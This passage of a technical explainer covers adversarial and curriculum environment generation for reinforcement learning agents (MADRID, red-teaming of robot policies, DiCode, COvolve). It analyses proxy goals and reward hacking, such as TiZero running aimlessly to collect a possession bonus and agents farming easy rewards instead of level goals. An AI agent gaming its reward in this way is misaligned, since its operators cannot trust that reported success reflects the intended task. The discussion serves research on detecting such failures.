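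Without the archive, a search for high regret could return hundreds of near-copies of one mistake. Its slots make the search look for bad situations all over the pitch. But two levels with the ball in different places can lead to the same mistake. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) counts failures by grouping records of what the agent did, which comes closer to counting kinds of mistake.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

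Let $V_\theta(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ be the average result for policy $\pi_A$ when it plays against $\pi_B$ from level $\theta$, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. With $\pi_T$ for TiZero, $\pi_R$ for the reference policy and $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy against TiZero,

$$\underbrace{V_\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)}_{\text{estimated regret}} \;\le\; \underbrace{V_\theta(\pi^*,\pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)}_{\text{true regret}}$$

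As in POET's populations, the inequality holds because no reference policy can beat the best possible one. Suppose TiZero never scores from some position, a reference policy scores half the time, the best policy always scores, and nobody concedes. The estimated regret is then 0.5, while the true regret is 1.

Unlike learnability, the estimate distinguishes a solvable level that TiZero always fails from an impossible one. When TiZero always fails, the estimate is 1 if the reference policy always succeeds and 0 if no policy can succeed.

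A low estimate, on the other hand, is weak evidence of low regret, because the reference policies may share the agent's fault. Of the 51 reference policies here, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero. If all 51 shared its fault, as in a group of CoinRun agents that all run right, the estimate would be 0 however large the true regret. Very early versions still act almost at random, so they might sometimes succeed by luck and reveal the regret. A reference policy with a different origin, such as one of the programmed opponents, is a better safeguard.

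The bound also applies to long-run averages, and four repetitions give only a rough estimate of one. Suppose the reference policy and TiZero each score half the time from some position and never concede. The true difference is 0, but the estimate will be 0.5 or more in 14.5% of cases by luck. A search that keeps the highest estimates will collect some of these lucky results, so the stored estimates are probably somewhat too high. Replaying the stored levels, as Rutherford and colleagues did in their test, would correct this.

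Finally, since TiZero also controls the opposing team, a high estimate doesn't show which team made the mistake. The reference policy may have taken a chance that TiZero misses in attack, or it may have exploited a weakness in TiZero's defence.

### What the search found

On random levels, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies, and the average estimate was just below zero. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version of MADRID that keeps the archive but fills it only with new random levels. This version kept up with MADRID at first but then fell behind because it could not build on the bad situations it had already found.

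In about 90% of the levels that MADRID collected, a reference policy that is weaker overall did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, although play lasted only 128 steps, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal. Late snapshots exposed larger shortfalls than early ones, and the programmed opponents were about as useful as snapshots from the middle of training. In one level, the estimated shortfall was 1.75 out of a possible 2, because the reference policy nearly always scored from a position in which TiZero nearly always conceded.

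In Craftax and Kinetix, editing stored levels had brought little or no advantage over random ones. It probably worked better in MADRID because the score relied on an outside comparison instead of the agent's own predictions, and because the agent stayed the same throughout the search. A level that was bad for TiZero in round 100 was therefore still bad in round 5,000.

By watching the levels with the highest estimates, Samvelyan and colleagues identified 11 kinds of failure. These are six of them:

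| Failure | What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Offside | Passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | Runs towards the goal and scores |
| Own goal | Shoots into its own goal | Counterattacks, often scoring |
| Poor shooting position | Shoots from a narrow angle, and the goalkeeper blocks | Moves to a better position first |
| Shooting at a sprint | Shoots while sprinting and often misses | Stops sprinting, then shoots |
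| Slow opponent | Tries to block the opponent instead of tackling | Walks past three defenders and scores |
| Aimless running | Runs up and down with the ball | Attacks |

### Wrong goal or missing skill?

High regret can mean that an agent pursues the right goal badly, like POET's frozen robot, or that it competently pursues a different goal. Samvelyan and colleagues don't sort TiZero's mistakes this way, so the classification below is an inference from their descriptions and from how Lin and colleagues trained TiZero.

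MADRID's mutations move the ball and all the players at once, so a stored level shows that something in the arrangement causes the agent's failure but not which part. To find out, one would change a single factor, replay the level many times because outcomes vary randomly, and see which feature the behaviour follows, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

The poor shots look like failures of skill, since TiZero is plainly trying to score. The sprinting may have an even simpler explanation. In this simulator a player who starts to sprint keeps sprinting until a separate action stops it, as Kurach and colleagues explain, and TiZero's players sprint all the time. They may never have learned when to use the stop action. An experimenter could force a player to stop sprinting just before the shot. If TiZero then scores, it lacked one useful action and had the right goal all along. (TiZero's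 designers block actions that make no sense in a given situation, so one would first check that this action was available.)

The offside passes are harder to classify. Samvelyan concludes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. But TiZero's input marks which teammates are offside, and Lin and colleagues show its defenders moving up in a line to catch an opponent offside. TiZero may make little use of the offside markers when it passes, or it may have learned a proxy goal such as "get the ball to the teammate nearest the goal", which usually works.

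A first test would keep the passer and receiver in place and move only the last defender, so that the receiver is sometimes offside. This also changes how easily the defender can intercept, so a second version should change only the offside marker in TiZero's input. If TiZero passes equally often in every case, its decision depends on the receiver's position and not on the offside rule.

That result would still fit both explanations. Putting an opponent in the path of the direct pass could separate them. If TiZero reliably finds another route to the same offside teammate, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. If it shoots or dribbles instead, it probably just misjudged the first pass.

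The own goals are more likely to be errors in unusual arrangements of players than the result of a proxy goal such as "shoot at the nearest goal". TiZero could have learned that proxy from its curriculum, because the early levels began close to the opponents' goal, where it would have worked well. But Lin and colleagues show TiZero clearing the ball with a long pass when it is under pressure near its own goal, and a team that regularly shot at its own goal would be unlikely to win 85% of its matches. Moving the ball carrier towards and away from its own goal, with everyone else in place, would help to decide between the two explanations. A proxy goal should produce such shots from any position within range, while an isolated error should disappear after small shifts.

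The aimless running is the most suspicious case, because the training reward included a bonus of 0.0001 for every step in which the team has the ball. With TiZero's discount factor of 0.999, keeping the ball for ever is worth at most

$$\frac{0.0001}{1-0.999} = 0.1$$

A goal 100 steps from now is worth $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. If a failed attack is worth nothing, a player whose chance of scoring is below about 11% does better by keeping the ball. So running up and down could be a sensible response to the reward.

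In that case, the reward would be at fault, as with the agents that hunted monsters in the Zelda-like game. MADRID can detect the problem because its score counts only goals. A search that used TiZero's training reward would have credited the player for keeping the ball, so the estimated regret would have been lower.

The experimenter can vary the path to the goal by removing the defenders in front of the player. If the player then attacks immediately, it was judging whether an attack would succeed. If it keeps running up and down in front of the open path, either it values possession for its own sake or the network is stuck in a loop. Placing an opponent nearby would distinguish these two possibilities, because a player that values possession should dodge the tackle.

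### Robots that reach for an empty spot

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar archive search to robot arms. The networks it tests turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", into movements. The search varies 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colours. If a change means the instruction no longer matches the scene, for example by moving the bowl far from the plate, a program repairs the level with the smallest possible shift. The archive sorts levels by the network's internal activity at the start of an attempt, so the search aims for variety in how the network responds to a scene.

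The score is the failure rate over four attempts, but it drops to zero if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because they later retrain each network on its own successes, and a level without any gives it nothing to imitate. But the rule also gives zero to solvable levels that the network always fails, a problem MADRID avoids. When they drew about 800 levels at random from the whole range, one network, π0-FAST, produced no level with a mixture of successes and failures. A stronger network, π0.5, produced about 179. So more than a fifth of such levels are solvable, yet π0-FAST's failures on them all score zero. The search could have found these levels by using π0.5 as a reference policy.

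Retraining π0.5 on the levels from the search raised its success rate on similar held-out levels from 38% to 82%. Its success rate on the original tasks fell from 98.4% to 95.6%.

Before this retraining, the network often moved a real robot arm's gripper to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl. Zhao and colleagues think it had picked up spatial patterns from its training data, much as the mouse learned to go to the corner. After retraining, it moved the gripper to the bowl more consistently. But a constant error in judging distances through a real camera could also make the gripper miss on the same side each time. Moving only the bowl would distinguish these explanations. The gripper would still go to the old spot if the network had learned a location, whereas the wrong spot would move with the bowl if the network was misjudging distance.

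## DiCode: a language model writes game levels for a learning agent

MADRID's levels are lists of coordinates, and the search on robot arms varies 25 numbers. A program can describe many more kinds of level, and language models can write programs. In *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model invents tasks for a small robot in a physics simulator. It receives examples of tasks that earlier agents learned or failed to learn, proposes a new one in words, and writes the world, the reward and a test of success in Python. A further query filters out tasks that add nothing interesting to the old ones. In one run, agents learned 16 of the 22 tasks they trained on. The full system also produced significantly more varied tasks than versions without the archive of earlier tasks or without the filter.

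*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) used a language model to write obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. After each round of training, the language model revised the courses that had produced the best policy, based on that policy's success rates. On 20 simulated courses that were new to the robot, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than a policy trained on human-designed courses. It also worked on a real robot, which jumped gaps of up to 75 cm.

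*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduces DiCode, which trains a single agent to play Craftax, the survival game written in JAX. A language model writes easier or more focused versions of the game for the agent to practice on. *OMNI-EPIC*, by contrast, trains a separate agent for each task and doesn't work toward a particular final task.

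### From a parent level to a new one

A DiCode level is a short Python program that builds the starting state with 15 functions, which can place blocks and monsters, choose the floor and equip the player. The program also adjusts some of the rules through 12 numbers, such as how hard monsters hit, how fast the player gets hungry and how many monsters the player must kill before the ladder down opens. Finally, it chooses a list of the game's own achievements as the goal, and the attempt ends in success when the agent has completed all of them. The ordinary game engine runs everything else, so the language model cannot produce a world with broken physics.

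The program usually draws a new map for each attempt. Strictly speaking, it is a small generator rather than one concrete level, but Mitsides and colleagues call it a level and give the whole program one success rate. These four come from a single run:

| Level | Starting state | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Surface; iron, coal and a stone pickaxe in hand; crafting table and furnace in place; ladder open | Make iron armour, enter the dungeon |
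| 143, made from 112 | Surface; some wood and stone and a wooden pickaxe; no table or furnace; ladder open | As in 112, and also collect coal and iron, place a table and a furnace |
| 287 | As in 143, but with more monsters, and the ladder opens after eight kills | Make iron armour, enter the dungeon, defeat a zombie and a skeleton |
| 532 | Dungeon; stone tools, one iron and one coal; ladder open; gnomes near the ladder on the floor below | Enter the Gnomish Mines, defeat a gnome warrior |

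To make a new level, DiCode first picks a parent from its archive. The agent must succeed in the parent at least half the time, and in every level already made from that parent it must succeed less than a quarter of the time. A level with no offspring also qualifies. Among the candidates, the chance of selection is proportional to learnability. With $p$ for the agent's success rate in a level,

$$P(\text{parent } i) = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}$$

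where the sum runs over all candidates. A parent that the agent solves 50% of the time is therefore almost three times as likely to be chosen as one it solves 90% of the time (0.25 against 0.09). The rule about offspring spreads the search over many lines of descent. Once the agent gets a foothold in a child, the parent drops out, and the child can become a parent itself when its success rate reaches 50%.

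The language model, Qwen3-235B, then receives the parent's description, the agent's results there, and its success rate for each achievement in the real game. The model is instructed to identify one bottleneck in the real game and make one main change to the parent. If the agent is failing, the model can keep the goal and make it easier to reach, or shrink the goal. If the agent is succeeding, the model can add a new requirement, or keep the goal and change the layout. The model writes a detailed description of the new level, and a second query, which includes similar earlier programs as examples, turns it into code.

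Before training on a level, DiCode runs the agent in it briefly and throws away programs that crash. About 60% pass. When the system needs ten levels, it requests 12 programs. Those that pass fill about 71% of the places on average, and old levels fill the rest. The check doesn't establish that a level is solvable or that the program matches its description.

DiCode always spends 20% of its training on the real game. This keeps the agent from adapting only to the artificial levels and provides the success rates that the language model needs. DiCode adds new levels every second cycle. In those cycles, new levels take up 53% of the training and replayed levels 27%. In the other cycles, replayed levels take up the remaining 80%. Prioritized level replay chooses which levels to replay by scoring them on learnability.

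### Better armour and the first gnomes

Mitsides and colleagues trained each method for 2 billion steps with 8 random seeds. DiCode's total included the steps it spent in generated levels. They then tested the agents in 1,024 new worlds of the real game. DiCode's agents reached a mean return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the strongest baseline. All the achievements together are worth 226 points, so DiCode reached about 21% of the maximum and the baseline about 18%.

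Neither level replay nor sampling for learnability beat the strongest baseline, which was ordinary training on the game with no curriculum. Both methods can choose only among the game's random seeds, which determine the terrain, so they cannot start the player on a lower floor with a sword.

DiCode's advantage was largest in the later parts of the game. Its agents made iron armour in 47% of games, against 15% for the best baseline, and entered the Gnomish Mines in 32%, against 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of games and a gnome archer in 11%, against 0% for the baselines in both cases.

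To find out which parts of the system mattered, Mitsides and colleagues removed or weakened them one at a time, with 5 seeds for each variant:

| Variant | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
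| Language model gets no parent and no results | 41.12 |

When the language model could set goals but not change the starting state or the rules, most of the gain disappeared. An agent learns little from a distant goal it never gets near, but it can learn from starting next to a gnome. Feedback mattered just as much. Without it, the agents did no better than with ordinary training, even though the model could still change everything the interface allows. Similarly, when Liang and colleagues had their language model make the robot's courses harder each round without receiving any results, the policy improved at first and then got worse.

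Choosing parents at random lowered the mean return by only about two points, but success against the gnome warrior fell from 14.7% to 0.6% and against the archer from 11.2% to 0.1%. A skill that few agents reach has little effect on the mean return, and the same is true of a proxy goal that rarely lowers an agent's return.

The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks because DiCode used more time and hardware. It took about 32 hours per run, while ordinary training took about 9, so the baseline could have played roughly three and a half times as many steps in the same time. Much of the extra time went into compiling the new programs, because JAX must recompile whenever the environment's logic changes. DiCode also used four separate graphics processors to run the language model.

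The other gap is that no baseline used the same interface without a language model. A program that randomly edited inventories, floors and monsters, and kept the levels with the highest learnability, would do for Craftax roughly what ACCEL does for mazes. Comparing it with DiCode would separate the value of the interface from the value of the model's judgement. The smaller models did worse with an identical interface, so judgement clearly has some effect. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) has since proposed a curriculum for Craftax that uses no language model.

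### The agent that ignored its goals

DiCode's levels had a problem that never arose in the mazes. The real game rewards many easy things, such as collecting wood or eating, and the generated levels inherited these rewards. The agent collected them and ignored the goal the language model had set, so a level meant to teach armour-making taught no more than the ordinary game.

Ending the attempt at the goal makes this worse, as an example with level 112 shows. Entering the dungeon is worth 3 points. Suppose the agent has made its armour and is standing at the ladder. If it goes down, it gets the 3 points and the attempt is over. But 18 of the game's one-point achievements are still open to it on the surface. Suppose it can expect to collect 8 of these first, with a probability $q$ of dying before it gets back to the ladder. Leaving the discount aside, and counting the 8 points either way, the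 detour pays if

$$8 + 3(1-q) > 3$$

This holds for every $q$, even if the agent is certain to die. An agent that never goes down the ladder is responding sensibly to its reward.

Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for completing the level's goal. The reward in a generated level became

$$r_{\text{level}} = r_{\text{game}} \cdot \mathbb{I}_{\text{init}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{success}} \cdot B_t, \qquad B_t = \max(d,\; 2R_{t-1})$$

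Here $r_{\text{game}}$ is the game's usual reward. The factor $\mathbb{I}_{\text{init}}$ is 0 for achievements that the starting state already satisfies and 1 for the rest, so an agent that starts with a pickaxe gets no reward for making another. $\mathbb{I}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 when the agent completes the goal and 0 otherwise. The bonus $B_t$ is twice $R_{t-1}$, the agent's average return in the real game during the previous cycle, with a minimum of $d$.

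Suppose the agent averages 15 points in the real game, so that the bonus is 30. Going down the ladder is now worth 33 points, and the detour pays only if

$$8 + 33(1-q) > 33, \quad\text{that is, } q < 0.24$$

The agent can still collect easy points on the way if it is safe, but it now has a strong incentive to survive and finish. The bonus grows with the agent's ability, so it stays important as the agent gets better at collecting ordinary rewards. At a return of 48.55, the bonus is about 97 points, while no single achievement is worth more than 8.

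The agent may still do better by ignoring some goals. If pursuing a goal means giving up about $R$ in other rewards, the attempt is worthwhile only when $2pR > R$, so the agent's chance of success $p$ must be better than even. In most levels the agent picks up points along the way, which makes the threshold much lower. But a hard goal far from any easy reward can still not be worth pursuing, and the agent's success rate on it will then stay near zero.

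That zero misled the generator. An agent may never reach the goal in a level because it has tried and isn't good enough, in which case the next level should be easier. But it may also be able to reach the goal and eat cows instead, and an easier level won't help if eating cows still earns more reward. The success rate and learnability are 0 in both cases, so the language model would wrongly treat the second kind of level as too hard and write its next levels for a weaker agent than the one it had.

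Strictly, this is a fault in the reward, as with the agents that hunted monsters in the Zelda-like game, because the agent did what got it the most reward. But it arises in much the same way as a proxy goal. Picking up nearby points is a good strategy in the real game, and it often leads to the goal in an early practice level too, because the goal there is something easy like collecting coal. When a later level has a harder goal, picking up nearby points no longer leads to it, but a capable agent keeps doing it.

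In the mazes, one reward function applied everywhere, and a person had made sure it matched the true goal. When a generator writes goals as well as layouts, the reward in any new level can differ from what the level is meant to teach. Nobody can inspect hundreds of such goals in advance. The bonus requires no knowledge of the individual goals and applies one rule to all of them, including those the model has yet to write.

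Every variant that Mitsides and colleagues tested included the bonus, so its contribution to the final result is unknown. The bonus alone evidently achieves little, since the variant that sets only goals also included it. A run with everything except the bonus would show how often agents ignore their goals and how much this distorts later levels.

### What the success test leaves out

The bonus makes the agent pursue whatever the program tests for, which doesn't always match the level's description. The stated objective of level 532 is to make the agent forge an iron sword before it meets the gnomes, but the success test requires only entering the mines and defeating a gnome warrior. The agent starts with a stone sword, so if it wins with that, it collects the full bonus without forging an iron sword. In level 287, the agent is supposed to make armour before fighting, but the test accepts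 the achievements in any order. The level also lists placing a table and placing a furnace as already done, although it contains neither and the agent needs both to make armour. If the reward follows that list, the agent earns nothing for two necessary steps.

These errors do limited harm because the language model only chooses from a menu of achievements, and the game engine correctly checks whether an agent has, for example, defeated a gnome. *OMNI-EPIC* gives its model more freedom, so errors can do more harm. In one of its published tasks, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, but the success test measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's. A robot that drives into the zone and leaves the cube behind passes. The reward for pushing the cube contains the same mistake, so training would encourage this behavior. When 50 people judged whether robots had completed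 their tasks, they agreed with the success tests 72.7% of the time.

The reward condition, that reward comes from achieving the true goal, becomes harder to meet as the language model is given more to write. DiCode helps meet this condition by restricting the goals, which reduces coverage somewhat. For instance, a level cannot reward the agent for leaving something alone, because the game has no achievement for that.

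### Room for distinguishing levels

Within those limits, DiCode can produce a much wider range of levels than the ordinary game. Suppose an agent has learned to hoard iron, as the mouse hoarded keys, because more iron is nearly always useful in normal play. The language model could write a level in which the player starts with plenty of iron and must hurry down a ladder, so that every detour to an ore deposit delays the player and risks death. Random seeds would hardly ever produce such a level, but the language model can create it with a few lines of code.

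The generator can also create regularities that lead the agent to learn proxy goals. Its instructions require exact coordinates and forbid vague words like "near", so Level 112 puts the crafting table and the furnace on the same two tiles in every attempt. If the player also always starts in the same spot, the agent can learn to walk to a place instead of looking for a table, just as agents in CoinRun learned to run to where the coin always was. Level 143 would expose this habit because it contains no table, but the language model removed the table to make the task harder, not to test for the habit. The four hand-written levels that start each run are safer in this respect because they place coal, cows and zombies at random within a few tiles of the player.

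Mitsides and colleagues have published the archives of five complete runs, with the code, the language model's reasoning and the agent's results for every level, so anyone could check how common fixed placements are. A direct test would be to move the table in a level that a trained agent has mastered and see where the agent goes.

Of the conditions, DiCode handles learning best. Its agent receives a list of the achievements that count in the current level, so it doesn't have to guess the goal when two levels look identical but have different goals. Such guessing caused the unavoidable regret in the T-mazes. A single agent trains on all the levels, so DiCode doesn't produce a population of specialists as POET does. But the agent still sees only part of the map and can't foresee every misfortune.

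### A search for progress

DiCode favours levels that the agent solves about half the time, and it asks the language model for levels that will raise the agent's score in the real game. It does not search for proxy goals. A level in which the agent always pursues a wrong goal has a learnability of 0, so it can't become a parent, and it returns to training only when the replay rule selects it because of its age.

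Every new level gets a share of the training before its score matters. In a cycle with ten new levels, that share is about 5% each. This may be enough to correct a weak bad habit in the agent, but a firmly established one would probably persist.

The language model's response to failure could even hide a proxy goal. Suppose DiCode is writing mazes for a mouse that always runs to the corner. It writes one with the cheese in the middle, and the mouse fails. The instructions say to keep the goal and make it easier, so the next maze has the cheese two tiles from the corner, and the one after that has it in the corner. The success rate recovers, but the maze no longer distinguishes a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner.

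However, the model also has an instruction to keep the goal and change the layout when the agent does well in a generated level but poorly at the same skill in the real game, because the agent may have learned something too specific. A fixed crafting table would produce this pattern. Comparing the agent's performance in the two settings could reveal a proxy goal that nobody had thought of, but it would miss a proxy that works equally well in generated levels and the real game.

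For that reason, the test in 1,024 new worlds of the normal game can't show whether the agents have the right goal. The results show that DiCode's agents can do more than the others, but an agent can gain the skills to reach the gnomes and still pursue the wrong goal in a situation that neither the game nor the language model has produced.

The score has another weakness, also seen in the T-mazes. Mitsides and colleagues point out that a level decided by chance can keep its high learnability forever, so level replay keeps returning to it. In DiCode, a success rate of just over 50% also makes such a level eligible as a parent and gives it nearly the highest possible weight. The language model would keep writing variations of it until the agent began to succeed in one of them.

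They think the danger is smaller in Craftax, where reaching a goal depends mostly on skill. Their main evidence that the curriculum works as intended is that the average success rate in training stays near 50% throughout a run. That average is less informative than it seems, because levels decided by a coin toss would also produce it, as would an even mix of levels the agent has mastered and levels it has no chance of completing.

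They suggest fixing this by considering how fast the success rate is changing. A level decided by chance shows no progress, so the search would drop it. Unfortunately, it would also drop a level in which the agent keeps pursuing the wrong goal, because that shows no progress either. Telling the two kinds of level apart would require a second agent for comparison, as in MADRID.

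## COvolve: a language model writes environments to defeat the current policies

In DiCode, a language model writes the levels and a neural network learns to play them. COvolve, which Sygkounas and colleagues introduced in March 2026, has a language model write the policies as well. Each policy is a Python function that takes an observation and returns an action, and COvolve trains no network during the run. Environments and agents develop together, as in POET. But COvolve chooses each new environment by how badly the existing policies do in it, and it keeps old policies in use in a weighted mix.

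Each environment is also a Python program, which draws a new layout for every attempt, as most DiCode levels do.

### One round of the loop

COvolve keeps an archive of environments and policies, with a success rate for every pair. A round has four steps:

1. The language model proposes several changed versions of the latest environment.
2. The current mix of policies tries each version, and COvolve keeps the one in which the mix succeeds least often.
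3. The language model takes the policy with the largest share in the mix and writes several changed versions of it. COvolve tests these in the new environment only and keeps the best.
4. COvolve adds the new environment and policy to the archive, fills in the missing success rates and recomputes the mix.

The prompt for new environments includes the code of the current policies and each policy's share of the mix. The language model can therefore look for a weakness in the code and design an environment that exploits it. The searches in mazes and Kinetix could use only the agents' results. In one driving environment, the model put a red car to the right of the agent's car to confuse the policy.

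Sygkounas and colleagues don't measure how much the model gains from seeing the code. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, where a language model writes policies for two-player games to beat a mix of earlier ones. They tested the policies in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs written by people. Policies written without any information about the earlier ones lost by about 614 points to the opponent that exploited them most. When the model received a verbal summary of the earlier policies, that loss fell to 67 points. The raw code was less useful than a summary when the model had one try, but more useful when it could revise its policy after seeing the score. So a language model can exploit what it knows about other programs, though reading their code once may not be enough.

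### The mixed-strategy equilibrium

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of several options, which in COvolve are the archived policies. At the start of each attempt, COvolve draws one policy according to these probabilities and uses it until the attempt ends.

To set the probabilities, COvolve treats training as a game in which one player picks an environment, the other picks a policy, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A mixed-strategy equilibrium is a pair of mixes, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. The policy player's half of the equilibrium is the mix with the highest guaranteed success rate. With $M_{ij}$ for the success rate of policy $j$ in environment $i$, and $w_j$ for the share of policy $j$, it is

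$$w^* = \arg\max_{w}\,\min_i \sum_j w_j M_{ij}$$

For example, policy A might succeed at a rate of 1 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while policy B succeeds at rates of 0.4 and 0.9. If policy A's share of the mix is $w$, the mix succeeds at a rate of $w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.6w$ in the first environment and $0.2w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.7w$ in the second. Increasing $w$ raises the first rate and lowers the second, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $w = 0.5/1.3 \approx 0.38$.

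| Strategy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A only | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Policy B only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Half A, half B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 38% A, 62% B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The guarantee is an average over many attempts, and it covers only the environments in the archive.

The equilibrium also doesn't remove policies with proxy goals from the mix. Suppose the two environments are mazes for a mouse, and policy A always runs to the corner. The cheese is always in the corner in environment 1 and seldom there in environment 2. The equilibrium still uses policy A in 38% of attempts, because policy B does poorly in environment 1. In environment 2, most of those attempts end with the mouse in an empty corner. COvolve would stop using policy A only when a better all-round policy appeared, such as one that succeeds 90% of the time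 in both environments. Picking the right policy for each environment would already guarantee a 90% success rate, but as with POET's specialists, something would first have to recognise which environment the mouse was in.

### Mazes, arenas and city traffic

Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve in three domains. In the maze domain, the agent sees the whole grid and must reach a goal tile, often by fetching keys for locked doors. It can carry only one key at a time. These environments began as empty grids and grew into large mazes where the agent had to open several doors in the right order.

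The second domain is an open two-dimensional arena where a disc must move into a rectangular goal zone without touching obstacles. Here the language model learned to build corridors, dead ends and long detours.

The third is CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. A car follows a fixed loop through a town, and the attempt fails if the car hits something, runs a red light or takes too long. The policy receives a short list of measurements, such as the distance to the next traffic light and the gaps to nearby cars and pedestrians. Over the run, the language model added more traffic and pedestrians, parked cars that narrow the lane, and drivers who brake suddenly.

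In all three domains, the latest policy did worse on some earlier environments, while the mix kept up its success rate across the archive. This is partly because COvolve selects new policies by testing them only in the newest environment.

A harder test is whether the policies work in environments that COvolve did not write. The researchers used three standard mazes and a second CARLA town with sharper turns, narrower lanes and more junctions. They compared the equilibrium mix with the latest policy alone and with a uniform mix, which gives every policy the same share:

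| Test environment | Latest policy | Uniform mix | Equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and a key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Unseen CARLA town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The equilibrium mix and the latest policy both get perfect scores on the test mazes, so the mazes can't show which is better. These mazes have at most one locked door and are much simpler than the ones COvolve generated. In the unseen town the mix scored higher, but the averages come from only two runs of COvolve, with 100 attempts each. The standard deviations are 0.05 for the mix and 0.09 for the latest policy, so a gap of 0.09 could easily be chance. The uniform mix's low score is clearer evidence that keeping old policies helps only if the weights are well chosen, since most of the earlier driving policies must have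 been nearly useless in the new town.

The main results within the archive come from a single representative run, and the appendix reports a second. Sygkounas and colleagues explain that every run produces different environments, so averaging over runs would combine scores from different tests. That is a fair reason not to average, but more runs would still show how often the mix beats the latest policy.

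To test whether the gradual increase in difficulty was necessary, they also had the language model write a policy for the hardest environment directly. It consistently failed, even after several revisions. Direct training had also failed on POET's hardest courses. With an older language model, GPT-4.1, COvolve produced simpler environments and weaker policies, but the mix of policies still beat the latest policy in the one run they report.

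Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly on the same tasks. In the first maze environment, the better of two standard algorithms succeeded 68.5% of the time, and in two later ones neither succeeded at all. In the arenas, the better algorithm's success rate fell from 88.2% to 22.5% and then to 0%. But the language model had a large advantage. Its prompt explains what every tile means and how to open a door, and it could already write standard pathfinding algorithms. Its best maze policy uses A*, a textbook search algorithm, to plan a complete route, and replans after every step. The neural networks had to learn everything from a reward they rarely received.

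### Keeping impossible levels out

COvolve looks for the environment with the lowest success rate, so, like the reward-minimising adversaries that Dennis and colleagues tested, it would choose impossible ones. In COvolve the damage would last, because an impossible environment would stay in the archive. Suppose the example above had a third environment in which both policies always fail. The guaranteed success rate would then be 0 for every mix, so all mixes would be equally good by the formula, including one that uses only the worst policy.

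COvolve prevents this with rules written by people. In the mazes, the language model must use a fixed set of helper functions without altering them. These functions search for a route from start to goal, taking locked doors and keys into account. If there is no route, the program draws another layout, up to 1,000 times. In the arenas, a similar check enlarges the obstacles by the radius of the disc and looks for a path between them. COvolve uses only environments that satisfy these rules for sampling and testing. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) instead restrains an adversary with a limited energy budget, of which stronger enemies use more.

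If the rules permit only environments in which some policy can succeed every time, the environment with the lowest success rate also has the highest regret. COvolve would therefore give the highest priority to a solvable maze in which the mouse always runs to the wrong place, whereas a search by learnability would ignore that maze.

A solvable environment can still be too hard for the policy writer. If every policy in the archive fails in it, the guaranteed success rate again drops to 0 and the formula no longer determines how to weight the policies.

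Solvability is harder to establish in CARLA because moving cars and pedestrians can block a route that was open a moment earlier. The prompt requires the language model to leave at least one feasible route, and it forbids buses and trucks because they might block the road. Other safeguards get traffic moving again when it jams.

These restrictions exclude some levels that could expose a proxy goal. Suppose a driving policy has learned to keep going along the route instead of driving safely. If an obstacle blocks the road for the whole attempt, a safe driver waits, while this policy tries to squeeze past. The rules exclude that level because nobody can complete the route. Even if they allowed it, the success test would count waiting until time runs out and hitting the obstacle as the same failure. In this case, both the level coverage and the reward would have to change.

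The reward is fairly safe within the permitted levels. The task is always to reach the goal or complete the loop, and in the arenas, separate code that the language model is not allowed to change checks whether the disc has arrived.

### Using regret instead

Sygkounas and colleagues suggest that future versions could use minimax regret to control difficulty, in place of rules made for each domain. Three invented candidates show how the choice would change:

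| Candidate environment | Best possible success rate | Success rate of the current mix | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic so dense that luck decides most attempts | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Maze with the goal in an unusual place | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Selecting the environment with the lowest success rate would yield the walled-off maze. If that maze were excluded, the same rule would yield the dense traffic, where the policies have almost nothing left to learn. Selecting for high regret favours the unusual maze, even without a check for solvability.

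Regret also has formal support. Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is a clear success or failure. The result holds however many levels are impossible. It also requires rewards within each class of outcome to differ by less than the gap between the classes, which is true when success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

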